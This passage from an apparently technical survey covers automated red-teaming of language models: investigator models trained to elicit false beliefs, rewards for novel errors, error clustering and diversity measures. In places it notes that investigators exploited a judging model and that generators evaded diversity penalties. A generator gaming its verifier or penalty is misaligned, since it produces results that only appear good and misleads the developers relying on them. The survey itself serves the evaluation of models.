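| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO made the prompts more effective but cut the entropy by more than half. For a passage about the red panda, the DPO investigator's prompt was largely a copy of the passage. The round 2 prompt listed names and measurements, as a fact sheet would, and the round 3 prompt read like the start of a news story about a genetic study.

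The combined model's average prompt is worse than the DPO model's, but its best prompt is better, at −0.528 against −0.621. If these are averages per token, as their size suggests, the typical probability of each token in the passage is about 59% with the combined model's best prompt, up from 54% with the DPO model's. A developer would hope for this result from varied prompts, since different passages may need different kinds of prompt.

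The rise in entropy is less impressive than it looks. The combined figure of 1.432 is exactly the mean of the four rounds' entropies, and round 2 accounts for 45% of their sum, even though its prompts worked worse than those from supervised training alone. Rambling also raises entropy. For example, the round 2 prompt about the red panda opens with threats to wildlife in general and then mentions a "Congo Red Panda", although the animal lives in Asia. Round 4 is better evidence for the method because its best score is slightly higher than the DPO model's and its entropy is nearly three times as high.

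In a longer test of nine rounds, most of the improvement came within the first four.

### Three thousand six hundred false beliefs

For hallucinations, the exact wording of the answer doesn't matter, so each goal is a false belief that the response should support. Li and colleagues made the goals by pairing questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, with wrong answers. One goal, for example, is the belief that matadors wave red capes because the color angers bulls. This produced 3,600 goals, but TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so many goals are different wrong answers to the same question.

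The target model, the chat version of Llama-3.1 8B, also served as the verifier during training. This is less of a problem than it would be in an open search, because the verifier only has to decide whether a response supports a given belief, not whether the belief is true. But the investigators were trained to raise this verifier's scores, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results involved prompts that exploited a judging model.

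Two investigators work in sequence. The first turns the false belief into a response that would express it, and the second turns that response into a prompt. In a separate test, Li and colleagues went directly from the goal to the prompt, and DPO did not improve on supervised training. Both had a verifier score of −1.13, while the two-step version reached −0.70.

Each investigator had 25 attempts at each goal, and a goal counted as a success if any attempt worked. Supervised training alone, the first stage, succeeded on 81.7% of the goals, DPO on 83.7%, and the combined model on 85.2%. The Frank-Wolfe rounds therefore added 1.5 percentage points to DPO's success rate, or about 54 goals.

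Li and colleagues also pooled the prompts from all three rounds of this experiment, which gave 75 attempts per goal, and the success rate rose to 93%. They think this suggests that different strategies suit different goals. But tripling the number of attempts would help any method, and they report no result for supervised training or DPO with 75 attempts. If every goal were equally hard and every attempt independent, supervised training would go from 81.7% to 99.4%. Goals differ in difficulty, so the real figure would be somewhere between the two. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from variety.

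The pooled result shows that some goals are consistently hard. Each round failed on about 15% or 16% of the goals, and all three failed on 7%. So when one round failed on a goal, the other two also failed on it nearly half the time, even though each new round had an incentive to write different prompts.

A varied prompt can elicit a myth without mentioning it, as in the matador example. The investigator's question was which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull, and the target model's answer was that the cape's movement and color stimulate the bull's instinct to charge. Only the movement does. A model might well give the correct answer when asked about the myth directly and still repeat the myth in passing. Li and colleagues don't report how often the target model gave the false answers to the plain TruthfulQA questions, so it isn't clear how many of the 85% could have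 been elicited without an investigator.

### Varied prompts are not varied errors

All of these false beliefs were on a list before the search began, so the investigator can find a new way to make the target model repeat the myth about red capes, but it can't discover an error that isn't on the list, such as a wrong date for a river crossing in the Paraguayan War.

The objective makes the same point. The variety of prompts and answers together is

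H(x, y) = H(y) + H(x | y),

where H(y) is the entropy of the wanted answers and H(x | y) is the entropy of the prompts for a given answer. The Frank-Wolfe rounds raise only H(x | y). The developer fixes H(y) by choosing the list. If 25 very different prompts all produce the myth about red capes, they are 25 errors by the usual count, but the developer has learned of one false belief.

After training a model to reject the myth, a developer can still use varied prompts to check that the model doesn't repeat it when the subject is bullfighting technique or Spanish tourism. The prompts are much less useful for finding other errors. TruthfulQA also consists of common falsehoods, which a model may have learned thoroughly, so even a perfect result would reveal little about how the model handles obscure facts it never learned.

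In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained generators to write several messages in a row, but they still chose the target behavior in advance. One goal was to make the target model retract a correct answer when the user challenged it. With a few thousand queries, the method succeeded 45% of the time on average, while fixed test conversations found few failures or none. The first version of the generator repeated the same message at every turn, so the researchers penalised overlap between consecutive messages and had the generator name a strategy before writing each one. Both changes made the messages more varied.

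### Rewarding errors unlike those already found

To look for new errors, a generator needs a reward that depends on the errors it has already found. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, built such a reward for models that answer questions about pictures. A question earns a positive reward only if it is valid and the target model answers it wrongly. The size of that reward is proportional to

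(1 − s) + 1 / (1 + n),

where s is the similarity between the question's embedding and that of the nearest earlier error about the same picture, and n is the number of stored questions that begin with the same two words. The first "How many" question gets 1 from the second term, and the tenth gets 0.1. Invalid questions incur a penalty.

Jain and colleagues trained a small generator on 1,000 photographs, with and without the two parts of this formula. The first row of the table shows the generator before training. The "skills" are abilities, such as reading signs or comparing parts of an object, that a program identified from the questions.

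| Reward | Valid questions | Wrong answers to valid questions | Skills tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 83.7% | 32.2% | 109 |
| Errors only | 89.7% | 66.7% | 108 |
| Errors, with similarity | 87.2% | 56.5% | 118 |
| Errors, with similarity and opening words | 83.4% | 47.6% | 126 |

Rewarding only errors doubled the error rate but didn't increase the number of skills. Adding both parts of the formula increased that number by 18. It also lowered the share of all questions that were both valid and answered wrongly from 60% to 40%, so a developer who counted only errors would have chosen the less varied generator.

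The improvement is less certain for two reasons. The number of skills is counted across all valid questions a generator wrote, including those the target model answered correctly, so it measures the variety of questions more directly than the variety of failures. Human annotators also agreed with only 75% of the judging model's verdicts on the answers.

The same idea could work for facts. In the earlier example, the target model gets 80% of minor battle dates wrong and 10% of everything else. Suppose the reward for an error is just 1 − s. After many battle errors, a new battle question might have a similarity of 0.9 to the nearest earlier error, so its expected reward is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. A question about drug doses with a similarity of 0.1 would have an expected reward of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The generator would then earn slightly more by asking about drug doses, even though it would find far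 fewer errors.

### How a generator can get around the penalty

A generator in training learns to repeat itself in ways the penalty doesn't measure. When Jain and colleagues counted only the first word of each question instead of the first two, openings were no more varied than without the penalty. Their similarity term also compares a question only with errors about the same picture. If a search for factual errors compared questions only within one Wikipedia page, the generator could ask for the date of every battle in turn without losing any reward.

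*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found a similar failure in mathematics, where one model writes practice problems for another. An earlier system, R-Zero, penalised problems that shared wording with others in the same batch. The penalty fell during training, but the generator increasingly repeated problems from earlier rounds. When GPT-4o compared new problems with the most similar earlier ones, the share it judged equivalent rose from 71% to 84%. The penalty missed these repeats because it only compared problems within a batch.

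R-Diverse keeps a memory of valid problems from every earlier round. It penalises a new problem for being close to any one of them, and for being close to them on average. To detect repeats that are worded differently, it has a model translate each problem into a short Python program with neutral variable names, then compares embeddings of the programs. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits can then turn out to be nearly identical to one about cars and wheels. With both changes, the share of repeats fell from 59% to 53% during training, which is much better than R-Zero but still more than half.

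Factual questions are harder to translate into programs. Answering "When was the Battle of Lutter?" and "Who won the Battle of Lutter?" takes different pieces of knowledge but no calculation. A version of the method for factual questions could reduce each one to the kind of fact it asks for, such as the date of a battle. This would be close to HalluHunter's record of weak relations.

### Doing without a list of false beliefs

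A search for unknown errors can start from correct answers, since nobody has written down the wrong ones yet. In *SPICE* (2025), a model learns to write questions from randomly chosen documents and takes each reference answer from the document. The same model then tries to answer without seeing the document. This method needs no list of misconceptions, and choosing documents at random adds some variety to the questions.

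An error search would need a different reward, however. SPICE is meant to produce useful practice, so it bases the reward on how much the model's answers vary over several attempts, which favors questions the model gets right about half the time. A question the model always gets wrong would get little or no reward, although it is the clearest sign of a knowledge gap. The reward could instead be the share of wrong answers, multiplied by a measure of novelty like the one Jain and colleagues use.

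Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, use no reference answers to train a generator to find questions on either side of the limit of a model's knowledge. They measure the entropy of the target model's responses, meaning how uncertain the model was about its choice of words, and reward the generator when entropy changes greatly from one response to the next. They treat responses with an entropy of 40 or less as within the model's knowledge and those at 170 or more as beyond it.

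This method can miss the errors that matter here, because a model that confidently gives a false answer has low entropy. Wang and Lu place a question about which treaty ended "the Russo-Persian War" within the model's knowledge, with an entropy of 26.63. There were several Russo-Persian wars, with different treaties, and the method doesn't check which one the model named or whether it was right. "Are there limits to human creativity?" has a much higher entropy, 211.29, but no definite answer, so its high score doesn't show that the model lacks a fact. The reward also has no term for novelty, so a generator could earn it repeatedly by asking the same open-ended question and then the same easy one in every episode.

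None of these systems combines reference answers from a source, a reward for wrong answers and a memory of past errors for closed-book questions. Training a generator this way would be hardest with the most accurate target models, because it learns from questions the target gets wrong, and those would be rare. Jain and colleagues' training method writes a group of outputs for the same picture and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a version for factual questions wrote 16 valid questions at a time for a target model that gets 2% of them wrong. The model would answer every question correctly in 72% of the groups, so all the scores in those groups would be equal and the generator would learn nothing from them. A developer could reduce this waste by starting from subjects where a search that needs less compute has already found errors, but the generator would then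 start without the subjects that search had missed.

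## Deciding when two errors are the same

A search that rewards new errors needs a rule for deciding when an error repeats an old one. Jain and colleagues compared embeddings and opening words, while the trivia grid compared topic, question word and length. Both rules are reasonable, but they could give very different counts of distinct errors for the same set.

### Six errors, counted four ways

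Suppose a search has found these six errors, all invented for this example:

| Question | False answer | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When was Clara Schumann born? | 1821 | 1819 |
| Where was Clara Schumann born? | Zwickau | Leipzig |
| When was Fanny Mendelssohn born? | 1809 | 1805 |
| When was Dmitri Mendeleev born? | 1836 | 1834 |
| What is the atomic number of niobium? | 42 | 41 |
| Which town hosted the 1936 Winter Olympics? | Berlin | Garmisch-Partenkirchen |

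The number of distinct errors depends on how the developer groups them:

- By entity there are five, because two of the errors are about Clara Schumann.
- By relation there are four: date of birth (three errors), place of birth, atomic number and host town.
- By subject area there are three: music, chemistry and sport.
- By kind of mistake there are two. Some answers are numbers that are slightly off, such as Mendeleev's birth year. Others are true of something closely related. Robert Schumann was born in Zwickau, Felix Mendelssohn was born in 1809, and Berlin hosted the Summer Olympics in 1936.

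The niobium error could be either kind of mistake, because 42 is one too high and is also the atomic number of molybdenum, the next element.

The Fanny Mendelssohn error belongs with the Clara Schumann error by subject, with the Mendeleev error by relation, and with the Olympics error by kind of mistake, so these groupings aren't just finer or coarser versions of each other. The most useful grouping depends on what the developer plans to do. Adding biographies of musicians to the training data might fix the music errors, while training the model to look up birth dates would help with errors about chemists too.

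*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the errors themselves, the categories researchers sort them into, and the underlying failure modes, which nobody can observe directly. The number of categories depends on how finely researchers divide the errors. The paper also treats repairs as a separate level, because one repair often covers several categories. A web search might fix all six errors above, which would make them a single group at that level.

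People can agree fairly well on the kind of mistake if the categories are broad. In *HalluVerse25*, Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin (2025) used GPT-4 to insert false statements into sentences from biographies. Two native speakers of each language then sorted the changes into wrong entities, wrong connections (such as a war turning "with" Japan instead of "against" it) and sentences that were mostly false. Their agreement was 0.75 for English, 0.72 for Arabic and 0.81 for Turkish, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But if dates and numbers count as entities, all six errors in the table are wrong entities, so these categories wouldn't distinguish between them.

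### Adding a description of the mistake

ProbeLLM, whose search alternates between new topics and variations on old questions, groups the errors after the search. Huang and colleagues want each group to reflect how the model fails as well as what the question is about. An embedding of the question alone can't do this, because it would be the same whatever the model answered. It would probably place the three music errors close together and the Olympics error far away, even though "Zwickau" and "Berlin" are the same kind of mistake.

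ProbeLLM therefore has GPT-5.2 compare the false answer with the reference answer and describe what went wrong. For the Olympics, the description might be "names the host of the Summer Games held in the same year". ProbeLLM then adds the description to the question and embeds the two together.

The question is part of the text, so its subject still affects the result and may dominate if the question is long. GPT-5.2's wording also matters. If it describes the niobium answer as "off by one", the error will move towards the wrong birth years, whereas mentioning molybdenum will move it towards Zwickau and Berlin.

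A developer could also tell the embedding model which similarities to look for. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) is about embeddings that follow instructions, and one of its test collections has two sets of labels, one for method and one for task. An instruction to group errors by kind of mistake might work similarly. Huang and colleagues don't report how much their added descriptions change the groups compared with embedding the question alone.

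### How HDBSCAN finds clusters

ProbeLLM groups the embeddings with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions separated by sparser ones. It doesn't require the number of clusters in advance, and it can leave some points unclustered.

The documentation for the hdbscan software library explains the steps. For each point a, the program finds the distance to its kth nearest neighbor, core_k(a), which is small in dense regions and large in sparse ones. It then replaces the ordinary distance d(a, b) between two points with

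max{core_k(a), core_k(b), d(a, b)}.

This leaves distances within dense regions mostly unchanged but pushes isolated points further away, so a stray error is less likely to link two clusters.

Next, the program links all points closer together than a threshold distance, then gradually lowers the threshold so that large groups break into smaller ones. If a piece that breaks off has fewer than a minimum number of points, the program treats those points as having dropped out of the group. If both pieces are large enough, it records a split.

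The program then has to choose between the larger group and the pieces. It gives each group a stability score,

Σ (λ_p − λ_birth), summed over every point p in the group,

where λ is 1 divided by the threshold distance, λ_birth is its value when the group first appears, and λ_p is its value when point p leaves the group.

Suppose ten errors about battle dates become a separate group at a distance of 0.5 (λ = 2). At 0.25 (λ = 4), they split into five errors about naval battles and five about sieges. The larger group's stability is 10 × (4 − 2) = 20. If each smaller group lasts until 0.2 (λ = 5), its stability is 5 × (5 − 4) = 5. Their total is 10, which is less than 20, so the program keeps the ten errors as one cluster. If the smaller groups last until 0.1 (λ = 10), their stabilities are 30 each, or 60 in total, and the program counts two clusters. The number of failure modes the developer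 counts therefore depends on how close together the embeddings place the errors within each smaller group.

HDBSCAN labels any point outside the chosen clusters as noise. In scikit-learn's *Demo of HDBSCAN clustering algorithm*, the default minimum cluster size is five, so a failure mode with only four known examples would not be counted. With that setting, the six errors in the table could form at most one cluster.

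### Finding where a pattern stops

A cluster is only a list of similar errors, so ProbeLLM has a language model describe what they have in common. If that model were given only typical errors, it might describe the pattern too broadly. For example, given a few wrong birth years for composers' relatives, it might write that the target model gets every musician's birth year wrong.

To prevent this, ProbeLLM selects a few errors near the center of the cluster and some near its edge. It pairs each edge error with the most similar question that the target model answered correctly. If the target gets Fanny Mendelssohn's birth year wrong but Felix's right, the description can be limited to less famous relatives. For very small clusters, ProbeLLM shows the model every error.

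The usefulness of the contrast depends on which questions the search asked. If it never asked about Felix Mendelssohn, the nearest correct answer might be about a football club, which would not help much. This step also describes clusters without splitting them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a cluster may contain several kinds of mistake, but the cluster still counts as one kind.

One of their examples seems to have this problem. In a cluster about database design, the target model stored authors' names in two places, which can make the records inconsistent. It also wrote rules that refer to other tables, which standard SQL (a language for managing databases) doesn't allow. These are different mistakes, and a developer might need to correct them separately. They may be in the same cluster mainly because both concern database design.

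### Many small clusters

Huang and colleagues applied the same kind of clustering to errors from existing benchmarks and to the errors ProbeLLM found.

| Target model | Clusters from benchmarks | Average size | Clusters from ProbeLLM | Average size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30.3 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 60.3 | 19 | 12.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114.0 | 11 | 13.6 |
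| Ministral-14B | 6 | 25.0 | 18 | 10.6 |

For Llama, about 240 errors ended up in clusters in both cases, so the number of errors doesn't explain the difference. ProbeLLM's errors were more spread out, at least in these embeddings. But questions from one benchmark tend to share a format, which could affect the embeddings. Two to six clusters is roughly what one would expect if the benchmark errors came from the same five tests that ProbeLLM started from and each test formed its own cluster.

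To see whether ProbeLLM found new failure modes, Huang and colleagues mixed equal numbers of errors from ProbeLLM and the benchmarks and clustered them together. Few clusters contained errors from both, so they conclude that ProbeLLM found many failure modes that the benchmarks had missed. Writing style could also explain part of the separation, because a language model wrote ProbeLLM's questions. A fairer test would have the same model rewrite the benchmark questions in its own style before clustering.

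ProbeLLM also left many errors outside every cluster, from 32% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 37% for ProbeLLM, 61% for AutoDetect and 77% for PAIR. Huang and colleagues treat a lower share as a sign of cleaner results. But a search that found a thousand rewordings of one error would leave almost none outside the clusters, far fewer than a search that found a thousand unrelated errors. The cluster count ignores the errors outside the clusters, which may be among the most interesting to a developer who wants variety.

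### Whether the clusters are real

Huang and colleagues tested 25 combinations of settings, with minimum cluster sizes from 3 to 15 and five values of the parameter that sets k. For each pair of errors that shared a cluster under at least one combination, they measured the percentage of the 25 combinations in which the pair shared a cluster. The average was between 55% and 82%, depending on the target model. They take this as evidence that the clusters don't depend much on the settings.

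That is reasonable evidence that some errors belong together, but weak evidence about the number of clusters. Large clusters dominate an average over pairs. One cluster of 60 errors contains 1,770 pairs, whereas ten clusters of six contain 150 in total, so the small ones could disappear with little effect on the score. The average ProbeLLM cluster in the table has between 10 and 14 errors. At a minimum size of 15, a cluster that small would have to gain members or disappear. According to the hdbscan documentation, the parameter that sets k also has a "dramatic effect" on clustering, with larger values leaving more points as noise. Huang and colleagues don't report the number of clusters under each of the 25 settings, which would be the most useful figure here.

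They also showed five annotators four errors from one cluster and one from another, and asked them to pick the odd one out. The annotators were right 93% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. On a five-point scale, the annotators rated the written descriptions 4.3 for faithfulness to the errors, 4.4 for specificity and 4.5 for usefulness.

The clusters therefore make sense to people. But an annotator could often find the odd one out by subject alone, for example if four errors are about databases and the fifth is about opera. A harder test would use five errors about databases, one of them a different kind of mistake, to check whether the clusters reflect how the model fails, which was the reason for adding the descriptions.

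### More errors make more clusters

Across target models, the number of clusters rises with the error rate (correlation 0.864). Huang and colleagues infer that less accurate models fail in more varied ways and that the cluster count is a meaningful measure of diversity. However, each target model answered the same number of questions, so less accurate models also produced more errors to cluster.

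HDBSCAN needs a minimum number of errors to form a cluster, so the number of clusters it finds depends partly on how many errors a model has. Suppose two models have the same 20 failure modes, all equally common, and HDBSCAN can identify any mode with at least five errors. It would find about four clusters on average for a model with 60 errors and about 19 for a model with 200. The first model would look much less varied, although both fail in the same ways.

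The results for successive OpenAI models show how much this could matter. The last column is the number of clusters per 100 errors, assuming 100 questions for each of the four benchmarks.

| Target model | Error rate | Clusters | Clusters per 100 errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75% | 16 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 10 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 5 | 4.4 |

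GPT-5.2 made 62% fewer errors than GPT-3.5-turbo and had 69% fewer clusters, so most of the drop in clusters could come from having fewer errors. Huang and colleagues suggest that the newer models have eliminated whole categories of failure, which may be true.

Dividing by the number of errors doesn't fully solve the problem, because nobody knows how fast the count should grow as errors increase. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that the number of named categories grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of errors. At the rate they use for planning, GPT-3.5-turbo's extra errors would add only about two categories, far fewer than the 11 extra clusters. But they base that rate on broad categories and acknowledge that nobody has measured how the count grows with the number of errors within one domain. The number of small clusters could grow much faster.

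Settling this requires comparing equal numbers of errors, for instance by clustering random samples of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors, each the same size as GPT-5.2's full set. The two models would also need the same question generator. GPT-5.2's errors formed five clusters in the run above but ten in a run where Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions, though the error rates were almost the same (29% and 32%).

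### Having a model summarize the errors

Song and colleagues, who built SEA, used labels to explain the errors they found. They first embedded the paragraphs that had produced the most errors, plotted them in two dimensions, and picked out clusters by eye. These embeddings don't include the target models' answers, so the clusters mainly reflect subject matter.

For two of the clusters, a language model then examined each wrong answer and named the skill the target model lacked. It combined these labels for each paragraph, and then for each target model and cluster. One cluster, mostly about culture and the arts, includes errors from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini, with labels such as "Unfamiliar with Locational Details" and "Inaccurate Data Synthesis". The other cluster, about health and natural science, has labels such as "Over-reliance on Assumptions and Generalizations".

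These labels are too vague to be much use. "Unfamiliar with Locational Details" could equally apply to errors about rivers or football grounds. The individual errors are more informative. GPT-4o placed Clare Kenny's 2019 exhibition "If I was a Rich Girl" at the gallery Vitrine instead of Kunst Raum Riehen, and a series by the photographer Mimi Cherono Ng'ok at the Whitney Biennial instead of African Photography Encounters. With a label such as "names the wrong venue or event for work by less famous artists", a researcher could write dozens of further questions.

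Much of the vagueness comes from the instructions, which require the model to name a missing skill and leave out any specifics from the question or the answer. But someone who doesn't know where an exhibition took place lacks a fact, not a skill. Combining the labels twice probably removed more detail. Both clusters also received labels about chronology and patterns, which Song and colleagues interpret as possible weaknesses shared by many models. The overlap could also come from asking for such general labels.

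Song and colleagues got more useful results from a simpler analysis. They started SEA from random paragraphs and used a program to identify recurring topics in the errors. The ten topics included baseball, railway projects and Russian districts. A developer could use these to decide what to ask the models about next, though they don't explain why the models failed.

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, label each error more carefully. Their analyst model reads any available correct answers from other models, lists what a correct answer needed, and labels the first major mistake. A language model then groups the labels into categories without using embeddings. This produced 17 categories, such as "Computation Error" and "Output Formatting Error", from about 7,000 errors by 83 models on 35 datasets.

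Only one of the 17 categories, "Factual Error", is specifically about false or invented facts, and all six errors in the table would probably fall into it. The method can split a category by repeating the process on the errors inside it, so the same factual errors could form one group or dozens, depending on when the developer stops.

A developer can use more than one rule. They can record each error's entity, relation and subject area, along with a description of the mistake, and report a separate count for each. When questions are made from Wikidata triplets, as in HalluHunter, the triplet already gives the entity and relation, so those two counts don't require clustering.

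## Measuring how varied a set of errors is

Two sets of errors can contain the same number of kinds but differ greatly in how the errors are spread among them. Suppose two searches each find 100 real errors, and the developer sorts both sets into the same ten kinds. The first set has 91 wrong battle dates and one error of each other kind, while the second has ten errors of each kind.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) separates three properties that people call diversity. Variety is the number of kinds, balance is how evenly the items are spread across those kinds, and disparity is how different the kinds are from each other. The two sets above have equal variety but very different balance. Their disparity depends on what the ten kinds are. Wrong dates for ten different wars would be much more alike than errors about ten unrelated subjects.

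### Measures that use the sizes of groups

If n_k of the n errors belong to kind k, the share of that kind is p_k = n_k / n. Five common measures need nothing else, apart from a list of possible kinds in the case of coverage:

- The number of kinds, K, measures variety alone.
- Coverage is K divided by the number of kinds on a list fixed in advance, such as the 400 cells of the trivia grid. It depends on who wrote the list, and a single error is enough to cover a kind.
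- Shannon entropy is H = −Σ p_k ln p_k. It is zero if all the errors are of one kind and reaches its maximum, ln K, if all K kinds are equally common. Dividing H by ln K gives a normalized entropy between 0 and 1.
- The effective number of kinds is exp(H), the number of equally common kinds that would have the same entropy.
- The Gini-Simpson index is G = 1 − Σ p_k². It is the chance that two errors picked at random belong to different kinds, if the same error can be picked twice.

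For the set dominated by battle dates,

H = −0.91 ln 0.91 − 9 × 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.09 + 0.41 = 0.50,

so the effective number of kinds is exp(0.50), or about 1.65. The Gini-Simpson index is 1 − (0.91² + 9 × 0.01²), or about 0.17.

| Measure | 91 battle dates and nine others | Ten errors of each kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of kinds | 10 | 10 |
| Coverage of a list of 20 kinds | 50% | 50% |
| Shannon entropy | 0.50 | 2.30 |
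| Normalized entropy | 0.22 | 1 |
| Effective number of kinds | 1.65 | 10 |
| Gini-Simpson index | 0.17 | 0.90 |

The effective number, which comes from ecology, is the easiest of these to interpret. A set with 20 equally common kinds of error scores 20, twice as much as a set with 10. The Gini-Simpson index rises only from 0.90 to 0.95 when the number of kinds goes from 10 to 20, so it is a poor way to compare sets that are already varied.

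The effective number belongs to a family called Hill numbers,

N_q = (Σ p_k^q)^(1/(1 − q)),

where a smaller q gives more weight to rare kinds. N_0 is the plain count, N_q approaches exp(H) as q approaches 1, and N_2 equals 1 / (1 − G). For the set dominated by battle dates, these are 10, 1.65 and 1.21. A developer looking for rare failures may prefer a low q, but a high q is less sensitive to a few stray errors that might be the verifier's mistakes.

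Entropy, the effective number and the Gini-Simpson index use only shares, so they can fall when a search finds more errors. Suppose a search first finds one error of each of the ten kinds, which gives an effective number of 10. If it then finds 90 more wrong battle dates, the effective number falls to 1.65, although the developer still has all the earlier errors. The capped formula from Huang and colleagues doesn't have this problem. With a cap of ten, the value of the set rises from 10 to 19. The set with ten errors of each kind would have a value of 100.

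### Measures that use words or embeddings

A developer who hasn't sorted the errors can compare the texts directly. The oldest common method measures how many words they share. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, adapted BLEU, a score for the overlap between one text and a set of reference texts. It compares single words and short sequences of words. For a set V of texts, they defined

Self-BLEU(V) = (1 / |V|) × Σ BLEU(t, V without t), summed over every text t in V.

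A high Self-BLEU means the texts repeat each other's wording. The overlap scores for AutoDetect and the trivia grid measure the same sort of repetition.

Word overlap can understate or overstate how similar two questions are. "When was Clara Schumann born?" and "In what year did Robert Schumann's wife come into the world?" share few words but are about the same fact. The first question shares most of its words with "When was Dmitri Mendeleev born?", which is about a different fact. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) calls variety of wording "form diversity" and variety of meaning "content diversity". It points out that varying the form while keeping the content the same is fairly easy, but varying the content without changing the form is almost impossible.

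*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compares two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. In one set, the couple sometimes leaves the dog at home. The other set is almost entirely paraphrases, but it gets a higher diversity score from Self-BLEU, 0.593 against 0.486 (Self-BLEU is subtracted from 1 here, so higher means more diverse).

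They also compared 12 measures with GPT-4o's judgments of which of two sets was more diverse. For sentences based on GPT-4 Turbo's output, Self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o 48% of the time, which is close to chance, while the best measure based on embeddings agreed 81% of the time. But many of the sets contained nonsense or shuffled words. On well-formed sentences, Self-BLEU agreed 74% of the time, so it is a reasonable first check of how varied a set of well-formed questions is.

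Embeddings allow a comparison of meaning. The simplest measure is the mean distance between all pairs,

D = (2 / (n(n − 1))) × Σ d_ij, summed over every pair of errors i and j,

where d_ij is the distance between their embeddings. If errors of the same kind are at distance 0 and all others at distance 1, D is 0.17 for the set dominated by battle dates and 0.91 for the even set, almost the same as the Gini-Simpson index.

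With realistic distances, D can be higher for the less varied of two sets. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives an example with 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. The mean distance is 0.91, the highest possible, when four points lie exactly at each corner, but only 0.71 when the points are spread evenly over the square. A search that found four very different mistakes and repeated each one four times could therefore score higher than a search that found 16 different mistakes.

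The Vendi score avoids some of these problems. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start from a table K of the similarities between all pairs of errors, where 1 means identical and 0 means completely different. They divide K by n and calculate its eigenvalues, a standard set of numbers that summarize a matrix. These eigenvalues, λ_1 to λ_n, are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of the shares in the entropy formula:

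Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i).

For two errors with a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is 1.75. The score would be 2 if the errors had nothing in common and 1 if they were identical. If similarity is 1 between errors of the same kind and 0 between errors of different kinds, the nonzero eigenvalues are the shares p_k, so the two sets of 100 errors again score 1.65 and 10. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to the other Hill numbers.

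The Vendi score accounts for disparity, unlike the measures based on groups. If each pair of kinds in the even set has a similarity of 0.5, the set's score falls from 10 to 5.3. But the score depends on the embedding model used to measure similarity, so scores from different embedding models aren't comparable.

The score also counts variation within a kind. Friedman and Dieng show that if two or more groups have nothing in common, the score of the whole set is

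exp(H) × v_1^(p_1) × v_2^(p_2) × …,

where v_k is the Vendi score within group k. Suppose the 91 battle dates vary enough in place, period and wording to have a score of 5 among themselves. The whole set then scores 7.1 instead of 1.65, which looks fairly close to the even set's 10. A developer who wants to group errors by kind of mistake would find that misleading.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova found that the Vendi score can fall when items become more different. When they moved one of three points on a circle further from the other two, the score fell from 1.941 to 1.916, because it treats opposite directions as repeats. Two points on opposite sides of the circle score 1, the same as two identical points. The problem is probably rare with questions, whose embeddings seldom point in opposite directions. But Mironov and Prokhorenkova wanted a measure that rises when distances grow, treats a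 duplicate as worse than any new item, and changes smoothly, and none of the existing measures they reviewed did all three. They constructed two that do, but these take too long to calculate for practical use.

Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on sentences from Wikipedia. For variety, they built five collections of 10,000 sentences with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 topics, then checked whether each measure ranked the collections in the right order. They built similar series for balance and disparity. Mean distance, the most widely used measure, did so poorly that they advise against it. Graph entropy, which they calculate from a network that links the embeddings, did best. Its average rank correlation with the right order was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score, but it still fell short of the standard they had set for all three properties.

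Their collections were all the same size and contained ordinary sentences instead of errors, so the results don't show how well the measures would work on a few hundred wrong answers. Changing the embedding model also changed the results for some measures. An embedding model trained to recognize writing style couldn't measure the variety of topics.

### HalluHunter's coverage of its database

*Identifying the Achilles' Heel* uses a different measure to check whether HalluHunter's adaptive search neglects parts of Wikidata. It calls this weighted coverage:

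weighted coverage = |N(S)| / (|V| − |S|).

V is the set of all entities in the database, S is the set of entities that the search selected for its questions, and N(S) is the set of entities outside S that are linked to at least one entity in S. The measure gives more weight to entities with many neighbors because the researchers wanted to avoid focusing on rare facts that are hard to reach.

Suppose the database has only five entities. Clara Schumann is linked to Leipzig (her birthplace), Robert Schumann (her husband) and the piano (her instrument), and Robert Schumann is also linked to Zwickau (his birthplace). If the search selects only Clara Schumann, three of the other four entities are her neighbors, so the weighted coverage is 0.75. If it then adds Robert Schumann, all three remaining entities are neighbors of the selected pair, and the coverage rises to 1. But if it adds Leipzig instead,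 only two of the three remaining entities are neighbors, so the coverage falls to 0.67 even though the search has selected one more entity.

The table compares 5,000 questions from the adaptive search with 5,000 random questions. The adaptive search's coverage comes first in each cell.

| Domain | Yes-or-no questions | Four-option questions | Open questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
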